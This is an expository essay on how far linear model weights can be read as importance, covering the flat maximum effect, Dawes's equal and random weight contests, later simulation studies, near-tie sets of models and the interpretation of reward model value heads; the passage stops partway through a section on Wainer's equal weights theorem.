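# When many weight vectors predict equally well: what learned weights reveal

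## What a weight is and what people read into it

A linear model predicts an outcome by multiplying each input by a number, called its weight or coefficient, and adding up the results. Psychologists fit linear models to the judgments of doctors and admissions committees, epidemiologists fit them to patient records, and AI developers commonly use one as the last step in systems that score a chatbot's answers. People in all these fields tend to read the weights as a record of what matters. Yet very different sets of weights often predict almost equally well, which decision researchers call the flat maximum effect. Models that give every input the same weight often predict about as well as models with carefully fitted weights. A set of weights can therefore reveal less than it appears to, and how much less depends on the kind of conclusion a reader wants to draw.

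### A model of a car buyer

To explain what a weight is, Shanteau (1980), in *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making*, used the example of someone choosing a used car. A version with two inputs and invented numbers will do. Suppose a buyer rates cars out of 100, and this formula comes close to the ratings:

rating = 40 + 2 × (miles per gallon) − 5 × (price in thousands of dollars)

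Suppose a car's rating is 40 + 2 × (miles per gallon) − 5 × (price in thousands of dollars). A $3,000 car that does 20 miles per gallon gets 65 points, and a $5,000 car that does 30 gets 75. The weights are 2 and −5, and the 40 is a constant that raises every rating by the same amount.

The size of a weight depends on the units of its input, so weights of 2 for fuel economy and −5 for price don't show that price counts for more. If we enter the price in dollars instead of thousands, its weight becomes −0.005 and every prediction stays the same. Statisticians deal with this by standardising the inputs, which means subtracting each input's average and dividing by its standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values spread), so that every input has mean zero and variance one. If the cars on the lot have standard deviations of 5 miles per gallon and $2,000, a car one standard deviation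 above average in fuel economy gains 10 points and a car one standard deviation above average in price loses 10, so the two standardised weights are equal in size.

Standardising matters most when someone wants to add inputs up without fitting any weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), considered applicants to graduate school whose entrance test scores ran from about 500 to 800 and whose college grades ran from 3.0 to 4.0. If the raw numbers are added, differences in grades barely affect the total. Unit weights, which are equal weights of plus or minus one with only the signs chosen, therefore make sense only after standardising. But a standardised weight depends on the particular collection of cases as well as on the input. If every car on a lot has nearly the same fuel economy, the standardised weight of fuel economy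 shrinks even though the buyer's tastes have not changed.

Two related numbers measure how well the formula predicts the ratings. The first is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, which runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a plot of one against the other is exactly a rising straight line. It doesn't depend on scale, so doubling all the weights leaves it unchanged. The second is R squared, the share of the variance in the ratings that the model accounts for. For a model fitted by least squares, the usual method, R squared is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to only 16 per cent of the variance.

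Both numbers make a model look more accurate than it is when an analyst computes them on the same cases used to fit the weights, because fitting picks up chance patterns in the sample along with any that would hold in new cases. To avoid this, the analyst fits the weights on some cases and measures accuracy on other, held-out cases. In cross-validation, the analyst gets both sets by splitting one sample.

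### Four readings of a weight

Shanteau reviewed five formal theories of judgment and found that nearly all used the dictionary definition of weight as relative importance. They differed in how they measured it. Some researchers asked people directly how important an attribute was, others fitted a regression to people's ratings, and others looked for pairs of options that a person valued equally. These methods can give different weights because "importance" can mean at least four different things.

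The most modest reading of a weight is that it shows how a model uses an input for prediction. In *Reflection on modern methods*, Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020) discuss a model that forecasts which cancer patients will develop a blood clot in a deep vein. An automatic procedure selected two of twenty candidate inputs, the site of the tumour and the concentration of D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood only after the clotting system has switched on. D-dimer helps the model predict clots, but Arnold and colleagues advise against ranking the inputs of such a model by their contribution, because the size and even the sign of each weight depend on which other inputs the model contains.

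People also take a weight for the effect of changing the input. This is right within the formula, where raising fuel economy by one mile per gallon raises the predicted rating by 2, but changing the input in the real world may not have the same effect. D-dimer is a marker of a clot and does not cause one, so removing the protein would do nothing about the clot. An analyst who wants to estimate an effect has to choose the other inputs to suit it. To estimate how far chemotherapy raises the risk of clots, Arnold and colleagues would include the size of the tumour, which influences both the decision to treat and the risk. They would leave out the platelet count, because chemotherapy affects the risk partly by changing it. That choice suits chemotherapy and may be wrong for every other input in the same model. Epidemiologists call the mistake of reading all the coefficients in one model as comparable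 effects the "Table 2 fallacy", a term that, according to *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* (2026), Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland popularised in 2013.

Weights also give a trade-off rate, which is how much of one attribute makes up for one unit of another. In a linear model, it is the ratio of the two weights. For the car buyer, it is 5 divided by 2, so a car that costs $1,000 more keeps its rating if it gets 2.5 more miles per gallon. This rate is well defined, but it is easy to confuse with importance in general. The decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, whom Shanteau quotes, insisted that the constants in their own model "do not indicate the relative importance of the attributes".

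The UK government gives its analysts a similar warning in its guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024). Safety is very important to someone buying a family car, but it should get a low weight if all the cars under review are about equally safe, because it hardly separates them. The guidance therefore has people weigh the "swing" from the worst option to the best on each criterion. In the invented formula, if fuel economy on the lot runs from 20 to 40 miles per gallon and prices from $3,000 to $7,000, the swings are worth 40 points and 20 points, and fuel economy dominates. If fuel economy runs only from 24 to 26, its swing is worth 4 points and price dominates. Which attribute "matters more" to this buyer therefore depends on which cars are on the lot, even though the trade-off rate is 2.5 miles per gallon per $1,000 in both cases.

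The most ambitious reading treats the weights as a description of the process inside the judge. Dawes traces it to a 1923 article in which Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, proposed linear models as a way to find out "what is on the corn judge's mind". Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, made the method systematic for clinicians. He thought that weights indicate the emphasis a judge places on each piece of information, but only within limits. Suppose that the formula X + Y predicts a judge's ratings with 95 per cent accuracy. The square root of X² + Y² + 2XY predicts them exactly as well, because the two formulas are equal for positive totals, and no set of ratings could show which calculation the judge performs. Hoffman called such models "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite are called paramorphs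 because they have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. A paramorphic model of a judge reproduces the judgments without establishing how the judge reaches them.

His second example is more troubling for anyone who reads weights directly. One input correlates 0.40 with the judgments. A second correlates 0.707 with the first input and not at all with the judgments. Regression then gives standardised weights of 0.80 and −0.57. The second input would receive this weight even if the judge had never seen it, because it improves the formula's predictions by cancelling irrelevant variation in the first. Hoffman's own correction was to multiply each weight by that input's correlation with the judgments and divide by R squared, which here gives shares of exactly 1 and 0. This correction handles the example but does not resolve the ambiguity between X + Y and its square-root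 counterpart.

### Reward models

The same readings have reappeared in AI development. A reward model is a model that developers train on comparisons, made by people or by another AI system, so that it can score responses; they then use the scores to train a second model, such as a chatbot. The link between scores and comparisons is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for paired comparisons:

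probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The probability that one option is chosen over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

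A reward model is typically a large language model whose output layer, which normally picks the next word, has been replaced with a value head. The value head is a final linear layer that turns the model's internal activations into one score. In one of the reward models that Nadaf (2026) examines in *reward-lens*, the value head multiplies each of 4,096 activations by its own weight and adds up the products. This is the same kind of formula as the car buyer's, but with far more inputs, none of which are named.

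In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) try to name what each weight applies to. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations using a large dictionary of features, only a few of them active at a time, in the hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable theme. They attach the value head to these features, have another language model describe the passages that activate each one, and look up the weights. A positive weight on a feature labelled "ethical considerations" and a negative one on "harmful actions and advice" then look like a readable description of the model's values.

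A chatbot trained against a reward model takes on whatever preferences the scores contain, but a developer cannot tell from a score alone whether it reflects human values or some accident of the training data. Readable weights are attractive because they would let the developer check, and perhaps correct the model by editing a number.

Other researchers work with named qualities of the responses rather than with the internals. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that every human comparison depends on a list of qualities, such as factual accuracy, politeness and length, and a list of weights for their importance. Both lists can vary from one comparison to the next. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tests whether participants who call an attribute important also give more weight to a measurable stand-in for it when they reward AI responses.

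Such weights can be read in all four ways, and the readings differ as much as before. Nadaf carefully draws one of these distinctions, between a part's contribution to a score and the effect of removing that part. The value head is linear, so a score splits exactly into contributions from the parts of the network that feed it. But the computation that produces the activations is not linear, and other parts may compensate when one changes, so removing a part may not change the score by the amount it contributed.

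### Why the weights may not be unique

Each reading takes for granted that there is one set of weights to interpret. That assumption can fail in four ways:

- Exact equivalence: two sets of weights give identical predictions for every case the data could contain.
- Overlapping inputs: when inputs rise and fall together, a model can divide the weight among them in many ways with little effect on its predictions.
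- A flat optimum: one set of weights is the best, but large departures from it cost very little accuracy.
- Too little data: the sample is too small or too noisy to tell good sets of weights apart.

More data helps with these cases to very different degrees. A weight is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine it uniquely. Under exact equivalence, some weights are not identifiable. For instance, adding the same constant to every reward changes no Bradley-Terry probability. When inputs overlap only partly, a large enough sample will separate their weights. Those weights can still mislead because, as *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* points out, no coefficient represents the information the inputs share. With a flat optimum, a large sample will locate the best weights precisely, but weights some distance away will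 still predict almost as well. Samples are usually small, and *VAR* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that finite data makes several indistinguishably good models inevitable.

One response is to interpret all the models that perform nearly as well as the best, rather than the best alone. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many different models that describe the same data equally well the "Rashomon effect", after Akira Kurosawa's film about conflicting testimony, as *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) recounts. The near-tie set, or Rashomon set, consists of all models of a given class whose error lies within a stated tolerance of the best. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) extends the definition to several performance measures at once, with a tolerance for each. The analyst must choose the tolerance, and a larger one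 admits more models. A variable's importance then becomes a range across the set, an approach that *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) traces through several methods.

Suppose the car buyer's best-fitting weights are 2 for fuel economy and −5 for price, that they account for 81 per cent of the variance in the ratings, and that fuel economy and price are uncorrelated on this lot. Weights of 2.4 and −4 would still account for 78 per cent. Under both formulas the buyer prefers thrifty cars and cheap ones, but the trade-off rate falls from 2.5 miles per gallon per $1,000 to about 1.7, and the standardised weights are no longer equal in size. Someone who accepts a loss of three percentage points can therefore still make the claim about the signs, but not the claim about equal weight. For any set of coefficients, a claim about the weights needs evidence that it holds for every model that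 fits about as well.

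## Prediction contests between fitted and equal weights

Decision researchers learned how little the choice of weights can matter by holding contests. In each contest, they combined the same inputs under several rules and checked which combination correlated best with the outcome. In 1979 Dawes tabulated five such contests, which he and Corrigan had summarised in 1974. He called a linear model proper if the analyst chooses its weights to fit the outcome as closely as possible, and improper if the weights come from anywhere else, such as a judge's intuition, a random draw or a decision to make them all equal.

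### Five early contests

In the psychiatric contest, 29 clinical psychologists studied eleven personality-test scores for each of 861 patients and judged whether the patient's later diagnosis would be neurosis or psychosis. Two other contests involved predicting the first-year grades of the same 90 psychology students at the University of Illinois from ten variables, such as test scores, college grades and peer ratings. Eighty other Illinois students made the predictions in one of these contests, and 41 University of Oregon students made them in the other.

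Another contest involved 111 graduate students at Oregon, whom the faculty later rated on a five-point scale. The inputs were entrance test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college, and the judge was the admissions committee. In the last contest, people in a laboratory learned to estimate values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses by size, eccentricity and greyness.

The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes. A "model of the judge" is a regression fitted to the judge's predictions and then used in the judge's place.

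| Contest | Judges (average) | Model of the judge (average) | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Regression, cross-validated | Regression, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Illinois grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
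| Oregon faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

The Illinois grades show why equal weights attracted attention. Regression reached 0.69 on the students used to fit it but only 0.57 under cross-validation, while equal weights reached 0.60 without any fitting. Human judges did much worse. None of the 80 Illinois judges beat equal weights, and only 5 of the 29 clinicians did in the psychiatric contest.

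But the table is weaker evidence about fitted weights than it appears. The two Illinois contests share the same students and outcomes, so they provide only one comparison between equal weights and regression. The experimenters' formula for the ellipses treats the three dimensions alike, so equal weights tie with the best fit, as expected. That leaves three tests on real people. In the largest, on psychiatric patients, regression did clearly better, accounting for about 21 per cent of the variance, against 12 per cent for equal weights.

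The psychiatric sample had 78 patients per input, while the Illinois sample had only 9 students per input. Dawes thought this ratio explained why equal weights sometimes beat fitted ones. His rule of thumb was that regression needs 15 or 20 observations per input before it predicts new cases better than unit weights do. The Oregon faculty ratings fall within that range, because the analysts fitted three weights on half of the 111 students, yet equal weights still predicted clearly better.

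### Ten thousand random models

Several researchers had found that a linear model of a judge usually predicts better than the judge does. In 1971, Dawes explained this by supposing that the model keeps the judge's valid principles and drops the effects of headaches and boredom. He withdrew this explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972). He had begun to wonder whether the judge's weights contributed anything, and had asked a research assistant to try random weights.

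The researchers chose the sign of each weight from what they already knew, and only its size was random. They first scaled every input so that a higher value should go with a higher outcome. For example, a high score on the schizophrenia scale counted towards psychosis, and a high score on the depression scale counted against it. Each weight was then the absolute value of a number drawn by computer from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. The assistant built 10,000 such models for each contest and averaged their correlations with the outcome. Drawing from a rectangular distribution, in which every value within a range is equally likely, gave essentially the same results.

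With ten inputs, the largest random weight in a typical draw is more than ten times the smallest. Yet for the Illinois grades, the random models had an average correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.50 for the models of the Illinois judges. Dawes wrote that the results "surprised hell out of me" and reported that random models did better on average than models of the judges. This was true in both Illinois contests and for the Oregon ratings, but the random models did slightly worse for the psychiatric patients and worse by a larger margin for the ellipses.

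Equal weights did better than the average random model in every contest, and there is a mathematical reason for this. Suppose two uncorrelated, standardised inputs each correlate 0.40 with an outcome. Their sum correlates 0.57 with it, because the parts of the inputs that track the outcome add up while the irrelevant parts partly cancel. In general, take M standardised inputs whose average correlation with the outcome is c (above zero) and whose average correlation with one another is r. The correlation of their sum with the outcome is

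Mc / √(M + M(M − 1)r)

which is greater than c whenever r is less than 1. Dawes then applied the same reasoning to the random models themselves. Each of them correlates positively with the outcome. The draws favour no input over another, so averaging the models gives every input the same weight. The equal-weight model is therefore the average of the random ones, and it correlates with the outcome more highly than they do on average. A lucky random draw can still beat equal weights, and the argument has no bearing on whether fitted weights can.

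### Larger contests with opposite verdicts

Three samples of real people cannot show when fitted weights predict better than equal weights, because the samples differ in size, noise and inputs all at once. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, therefore repeated the comparison many times. They drew smaller calibration samples from large datasets, some real and some synthetic. They calculated weights from each sample by several methods and applied them to the whole dataset, which stood in for the population. Besides regression and equal weights, they tested correlation weights, which multiply each input by its own correlation with the outcome and ignore overlap between inputs.

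*Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"*, a statistician's blog post, quotes the paper's conclusion that regression coefficients "should almost never be used for social science predictions". The paper recommends them only where prediction error is extremely small by social science standards, or where there are more than 100 observations per input.

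The blog post accepts that this might be good advice for small, noisy samples, but treats it as an ordinary trade-off between bias and variance. Weights fixed at one are biased, since they are probably not the right weights, but they don't vary from sample to sample. Fitted weights are right on average but vary a lot when data are scarce. The post's main objection is that unit weights don't depend on the data, so they can't improve as more data arrive.

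*Simpler Isn't Better*, Nelson's doctoral thesis (Vanderbilt University, 2018), disputed Dana and Dawes's recommendation. Nelson partially replicated their simulations with the parameters restricted to a range that is very plausible for social science, and found that equal and correlation weights could perform quite differently from how they had described. The thesis recommends keeping least squares except in the very rare case where a researcher has strong prior knowledge of how the model's parameters are related.

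*A Monte Carlo Analysis of Ordinary Least Squares Versus Equal Weights* (Ayres, 2020), a smaller simulation, helps to explain the disagreement. Ayres built ten artificial populations, each with a million cases and four inputs. He drew 1,000 samples of 150 cases and 1,000 of 200 cases from each population, then tested the resulting weights on that population. Least squares predicted better than equal weights in 16 of the 20 combinations of population and sample size. Every sample had fewer than 100 observations per input, so following the 2004 rule would have meant not using regression on any of them.

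Equal weights predicted better than fitted weights only where all four inputs had the same correlation with the outcome, 0.30, and their advantage there was less than two percentage points of variance explained. They did worst in a population where two inputs correlated 0.50 with the outcome, two correlated 0.10, and every pair of inputs correlated 0.50. With samples of 150, least squares explained 45 per cent of the variance in that population and equal weights explained 14 per cent.

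Ayres did not test correlation weights, which the earlier recommendation also included. The correlations he used imply that these weights would explain about 28 per cent of the variance in that worst case, well short of least squares. In three of the milder populations, they would come within about a percentage point of least squares.

### When each side wins

These verdicts are easier to reconcile once the cost of fitting weights is set beside the cost of not fitting them. Fitted weights lose some accuracy on new cases, and for reasonably large samples the expected loss in R squared is roughly

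(1 − R²) × (number of inputs − 1) / (number of cases)

where R² is the share of variance that the best weights would explain in the whole population. Equal weights have no estimation loss, but they fall short of the best weights by an amount that stays the same however large the sample is. Fitting pays when the estimation loss is smaller than this shortfall.

The approximation works well for Ayres's simulation. In a population where the best weights explain 19 per cent of the variance, it predicts that least squares with four inputs and 150 cases will lose 1.6 percentage points, and the simulated loss was 1.5. For the early contests, it gives an estimation loss of about 1 point for the psychiatric patients. For the Illinois students, it gives a loss of at least 6 points if the best weights would explain around 40 per cent of the variance in their grades.

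No single number of observations per input can be right for every problem, because the number needed depends on how far equal weights fall short of the best weights. Suppose the best weights explain 20 per cent of the variance. If equal weights explain 4 percentage points less, regression needs roughly 20 observations per input to overtake them, which is close to Dawes's rule of 1979. If the shortfall is only 0.8 of a point, it needs roughly 100, as in the rule of 2004. Much of the dispute is therefore about how large a shortfall a social scientist should expect.

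When the inputs predict the outcome very well, the factor (1 − R²) is small, so noise has little effect on the estimates and a modest sample is enough. This agrees with the exception Dana and Dawes made for unusually small error.

The effect of overlap depends on how much the inputs differ in quality. If all the inputs are equally good and overlap to the same degree, the best weights are equal. If some inputs are much better than others, overlap makes equal weights perform worse, because the best weight for a weak input that mostly repeats a strong one may be zero or negative. When Ayres raised the correlation between inputs from 0.30 to 0.50, the average lead of least squares with 150 cases over equal weights grew from 6.0 to 8.9 percentage points.

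Older simulations fit the same pattern. According to Ayres, Claudy found in 1972 that equal weights did best in 16 of 18 populations when the sample size was 20. When the inputs had similar correlations with the outcome and low to moderate overlap with each other, equal weights did best at every sample size tried.

An analyst with real data does not know the best weights, and so cannot calculate the shortfall. Morris, in *Microcomputer Selection of a Predictor Weighting Algorithm*, compared least squares, an equally weighted composite and two other methods on several datasets. Each method predicted best under some conditions, but it was impossible to tell beforehand which would do so for a particular dataset. Morris used cross-validation to choose among them, which takes little time on modern computers.

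*The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) describes a compromise between fitted and equal weights. The regression penalises differences between the weights, whereas penalised regression usually penalises their size. With no penalty it gives the least-squares weights, and with a very heavy one it gives equal weights. Cross-validation can choose a penalty in between.

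### Contests in 2026

Fitted and equal weights still perform similarly in fields where the signal is weak. *Adjustment-Anchor Dependence in Formulaic Alpha Languages* (2026) compares them in finance, where each input is a formula meant to predict returns. Least squares had a slightly higher average correlation with the outcome, 0.0387 against 0.0373 for equal weights. Equal weights were steadier, since their correlation varied less relative to its average and their worst 60-day stretch was better. The paper also tests a compromise that pulls non-negative weights towards equality. The strongest pull worked best but did slightly worse than equal weighting.

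Economists face the same problem when they combine forecasts. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), which studies surveys of inflation forecasters, uses the simple average of the available forecasts as its benchmark because that average is hard to beat in practice. Equal weights suit this case because the forecasters all predict the same number, so their forecasts overlap heavily and often differ little in quality.

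Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* that equal weights can predict better than fitted weights when the errors in estimating weights are larger than the true differences in importance between the inputs. Ayres reports that Dawes and Corrigan thought unit weights might be preferable when the population is changing, but Lin and colleagues caution that research on such weights does not by itself establish that linear models do better in unseen environments. If an input's relationship to the outcome changes sign in a new hospital, a simple model will predict badly too.

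### Insensitivity as an advantage

Many researchers regarded the flat maximum as a nuisance because it kept them from telling competing models of judgment apart. Lovie and Lovie (1986), in *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction*, argued that this "curse of insensitivity" can be useful. If several scoring systems predict about equally well, an organisation can choose the one that is cheapest to build and easiest to use. Their examples were credit scoring and predicting sudden infant death. A lender or clinic can then use a short list of points that staff add up by hand instead of a formula that needs a computer.

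Equal weights can also help when there are no outcome data to fit. A graduate school might want to predict students' achievements twenty years later, but it cannot wait that long to choose its weights. Dawes recommended unit weights for such cases, and cited a decision about police ammunition in Denver in which policymakers could not agree on the weights.

The argument is persuasive if the goal is only prediction, but it doesn't help identify which input matters most.

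### Reading importance from a contest

Equal weights can predict well even when some inputs matter more than others, partly because the comparison with fitted weights depends on sample size. For example, if the best possible weights for four inputs explain 20 per cent of the variance and equal weights explain 19 per cent, then by the approximation above, equal weights will usually predict better than weights fitted to 150 cases and worse than weights fitted to 500. The importance of each input is the same at both sample sizes, so which weights predict better cannot be a measure of importance.

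The 10,000 models for the Illinois grades had random weights, so the input with the largest weight varied widely from model to model and gave no information about which of the ten inputs deserved the most weight. The models' predictions still had an average correlation of 0.51 with the actual grades. Someone shown only one of these models and its respectable accuracy could have confidently drawn an unfounded conclusion about what makes a good graduate student.

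The random models did contain a choice of inputs and a sign for each one. If the assistant had drawn the signs at random too, the average correlation would have been about zero, because every model would have been as likely as the same model with every sign reversed. Ten inputs allow 1,024 patterns of signs, and the researchers had used prior knowledge to choose one. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that "the whole trick" was to know which variables to look at and then how to add.

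Dawes gives several examples of simple models that predicted well. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded a number of features and rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the coded features did. When 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, they classified 44 firms correctly on average, while the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 48 correctly. Among 27 people at Oregon, the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments correlated 0.40 with ratings of marital happiness, although neither rate was statistically significant alone. Building that last model required knowing which rate to subtract, but not estimating any weights.

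The correct sign for a weight is harder to know when inputs overlap. In the population where equal weights did worst in Ayres's simulation, all four inputs correlate positively with the outcome, so a researcher choosing signs by common sense would make them all positive. But the correlations imply that the best standardised weights are 0.52 for each strong input and −0.28 for each weak one. Leaving out the weak inputs and weighting the other two equally would raise the variance explained from 14 to 33 per cent. Most of the failure of equal weights in this case therefore comes from giving the weak inputs positive weights.

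Even when regression predicts better than equal weights, its weights don't necessarily measure importance. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines physics datasets in which many inputs overlap, including one used to predict the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting from 81 properties. Overlap can give physically similar inputs large weights of opposite sign, even when the model predicts new cases well. Changing the strength of a penalty on large weights can also change the weights considerably while barely affecting accuracy.

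## How far weights can move before prediction suffers

An analyst can use a linear model's best weights and the correlations among its inputs to calculate how far the weights can move while the model still predicts almost as well, and which changes reduce accuracy least. The analyst can also use this calculation to distinguish two problems that people often confuse: having too little data to estimate the weights, and having weights that hardly affect the predictions.

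### The origin of the term

The term "flat maximum" comes from decision analysis. In the 1950s, researchers on perception began paying volunteers for correct answers. They assumed that people who wanted the money would respond nearly optimally, so their responses would show what they had perceived. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, pointed out that people who respond differently earn almost as much under such payments. They remarked that other researchers had rediscovered such flat maxima "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times".

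In one of their examples, a volunteer has to say which of two objects is brighter, and earns one cent for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. On each trial, the volunteer has a probability that the first object is brighter, and every probability from 0 to 1 is equally common. The best policy is to answer "first" whenever this probability is above one half, which earns 0.75 cents per trial on average. A volunteer who answers "first" only when the probability is above three quarters still earns 0.69 cents, about 8 per cent less. The loss is small because the stricter rule changes the answer only when the probability is between one half and three quarters, where the evidence is fairly balanced. Drawing a new cutoff at random on every trial reduces average earnings by only about 11 per cent from the best policy.

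With a cutoff of p, the average winnings are 0.75 − (p − 0.5)² cents. The loss grows with the square of the error, so an error one fifth as large reduces the winnings by one twenty-fifth as much. Most smooth functions behave this way near a maximum, where the slope is zero.

Von Winterfeldt and Edwards thought it was good for decision-makers that large mistakes often reduce their payoffs only slightly, but bad for anyone trying to infer how they decide. For example, researchers who study how well people hear a faint tone estimate a sensitivity score from their answers. If a listener's cutoff for reporting a tone varies from trial to trial, the estimated score can be 1.4 when the true score is 2.0, yet the listener loses less than 10 per cent of the possible earnings. The listener therefore has little reason to keep the cutoff steady. People who interpret a model's weights face the same difficulty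 as the experimenter.

### What a change of weights costs

Suppose that every input and the outcome are standardised. Let b be the list of weights that predicts best in the whole population, and let a be any other list. The errors of the best model are uncorrelated with every input, because otherwise a change in the weights would reduce them. The error under a is the best model's error plus the difference between the two models' predictions. These two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and the variance explained falls by

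loss = (b − a)′R(b − a)

Here R is the matrix of correlations among the inputs, which is separate from R squared. With two inputs that correlate r, and weights that differ from the best ones by d₁ and d₂, the loss is

d₁² + d₂² + 2r·d₁·d₂

With one input, the loss in explained variance is the square of the change in the weight. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) gives an example based on unpublished work by Bert Green. If the best weight is 0.9, the model explains 81 per cent of the variance, and any weight between 0.8 and 1 explains at least 80 per cent. Green called this the "flabbiness of regression".

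Weights can move much further before prediction suffers when the inputs are correlated. For example, if two inputs correlate 0.9 and their best weights are 0.4 each, the model explains 60.8 per cent of the variance. The table gives the loss for several other pairs of weights, and the loss the same changes would cause if the inputs were uncorrelated.

| Weights | Loss if the inputs correlate 0.9 | Loss if they are uncorrelated |
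|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 0.62 and 0.18 | 0.010 | 0.097 |
| 0.80 and 0 | 0.032 | 0.320 |

Someone willing to give up one percentage point of explained variance could therefore use weights of 0.62 and 0.18, or 0.18 and 0.62. The first pair makes the first input look more than three times as important as the second, and the second pair reverses this. Giving up 3.2 points would allow the second input's weight to be zero. If the inputs were uncorrelated, a loss of one point would allow a shift of only 0.07 from one weight to the other.

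Moving weight from one input to the other hurts prediction only slightly here because the inputs are nearly interchangeable. A shift of t changes each prediction by t times the difference between the two inputs, which has a variance of only 0.2. Raising both weights by t changes each prediction by t times the sum of the inputs, which has a variance of 3.8.

For a linear model, the near-tie set contains all weights within a loss T of the best weights, b. It is an ellipse centred on b, or an ellipsoid if there are more than two inputs. Its axes follow the eigenvectors of R, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the change in predictions when the weights move one unit along that eigenvector. The set extends √(T/λ) from the centre along each axis, so it is longest where the eigenvalue is smallest. The eigenvalues in the example are 1.9 and 0.1. For a loss of 0.01, the ellipse extends 0.07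 in the direction that raises both weights and 0.32 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other.

A similar formula gives the range of a single weight when the others are free to adjust. If the other inputs explain a share S of input j's variance, weight j can move by up to

√(T / (1 − S))

in either direction. In the example S is 0.81, so each weight can be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.63 at a loss of one point. If the other inputs explained 99 per cent of an input's variance, its weight could move by a full unit.

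Within the same loss, the sum of the two weights stays between about 0.70 and 0.90, while their difference can be anything from −0.45 to 0.45. A reader can therefore conclude much more safely that the combined weight is large than that the two inputs are weighted equally. If the correlation between the inputs were −0.9, changing the difference would harm prediction more than changing the sum. Getting the trade-off between inputs wrong would then make predictions much worse, a problem that *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* examines.

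The loss formula counts errors in the overall scale of the weights as well as in their relative sizes. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of cases unchanged but increases the squared error. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, therefore preferred to compare models by their squared correlation with the outcome. The choice of measure makes little difference for the overlapping inputs, where dropping the second input loses 3.0 points by Rozeboom's measure and 3.2 by squared error. It matters more for the uncorrelated inputs. By squared error, weights of 0.8 and 0 lose all of the 32 per cent that the best weights would explain, but once rescaled, their predictions explain 16 per cent.

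### Wilks and models without an outcome

In 1938, the statistician Samuel Wilks studied a related question in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables when there is no dependent variable*. He compared weighted sums of the same inputs with each other instead of with an outcome. According to Wainer, Wilks proved that almost any choice of weights gives the same predictions if there are enough inputs, they correlate positively, and they all point in the right direction.

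When inputs are correlated, having more of them makes predictions less sensitive to the choice of weights. Suppose every pair of inputs correlates 0.4, and two unrelated sets of weights each have a standard deviation half as large as their mean. The two weighted sums correlate 0.92 with 3 inputs, 0.98 with 20, and 0.996 with 100. The variation the inputs share accumulates in both sums, while the effects of the unequal weights partly cancel. If the inputs were uncorrelated, the two sums would correlate only 0.80, regardless of the number of inputs.

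Before computers, this helped people who scored tests by hand. Connolly (1979), in *A Measurement Model Approach to the Construction of Simple Linear Composite Measures*, reports that in 1950 Harold Gulliksen advised considering unequal weights only when combining fewer than ten measures.

But two weighted sums can agree with each other without measuring what the analyst wants. Connolly considers two measures meant to capture the same trait, with a correlation of 0.707. If they correlate only because both reflect the trait, each correlates 0.84 with it and their sum correlates about 0.91. But two intelligence tests might also agree because both require people to read instructions. If such an influence explains the whole correlation, the measures and their sum may have nothing to do with the trait. The weights would make equally little difference in both cases.

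Two sums can correlate highly and still differ in accuracy. If they correlate 0.98 and one correlates 0.50 with an outcome, the other's correlation with that outcome can be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.66. The extremes are unlikely in practice, since they occur only when the two sums together determine the outcome completely. Still, the loss formula is a more direct test of whether two models predict equally well than the correlation between their predictions.

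### Wainer's equal weights theorem

In his paper subtitled "It Don't Make No Nevermind", Wainer tried to explain why equal weights had done so well in prediction contests. He considered k uncorrelated, standardised inputs whose best weights are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75. By his theorem, replacing each weight with 0.5 reduces explained variance by less than k/96 on average.

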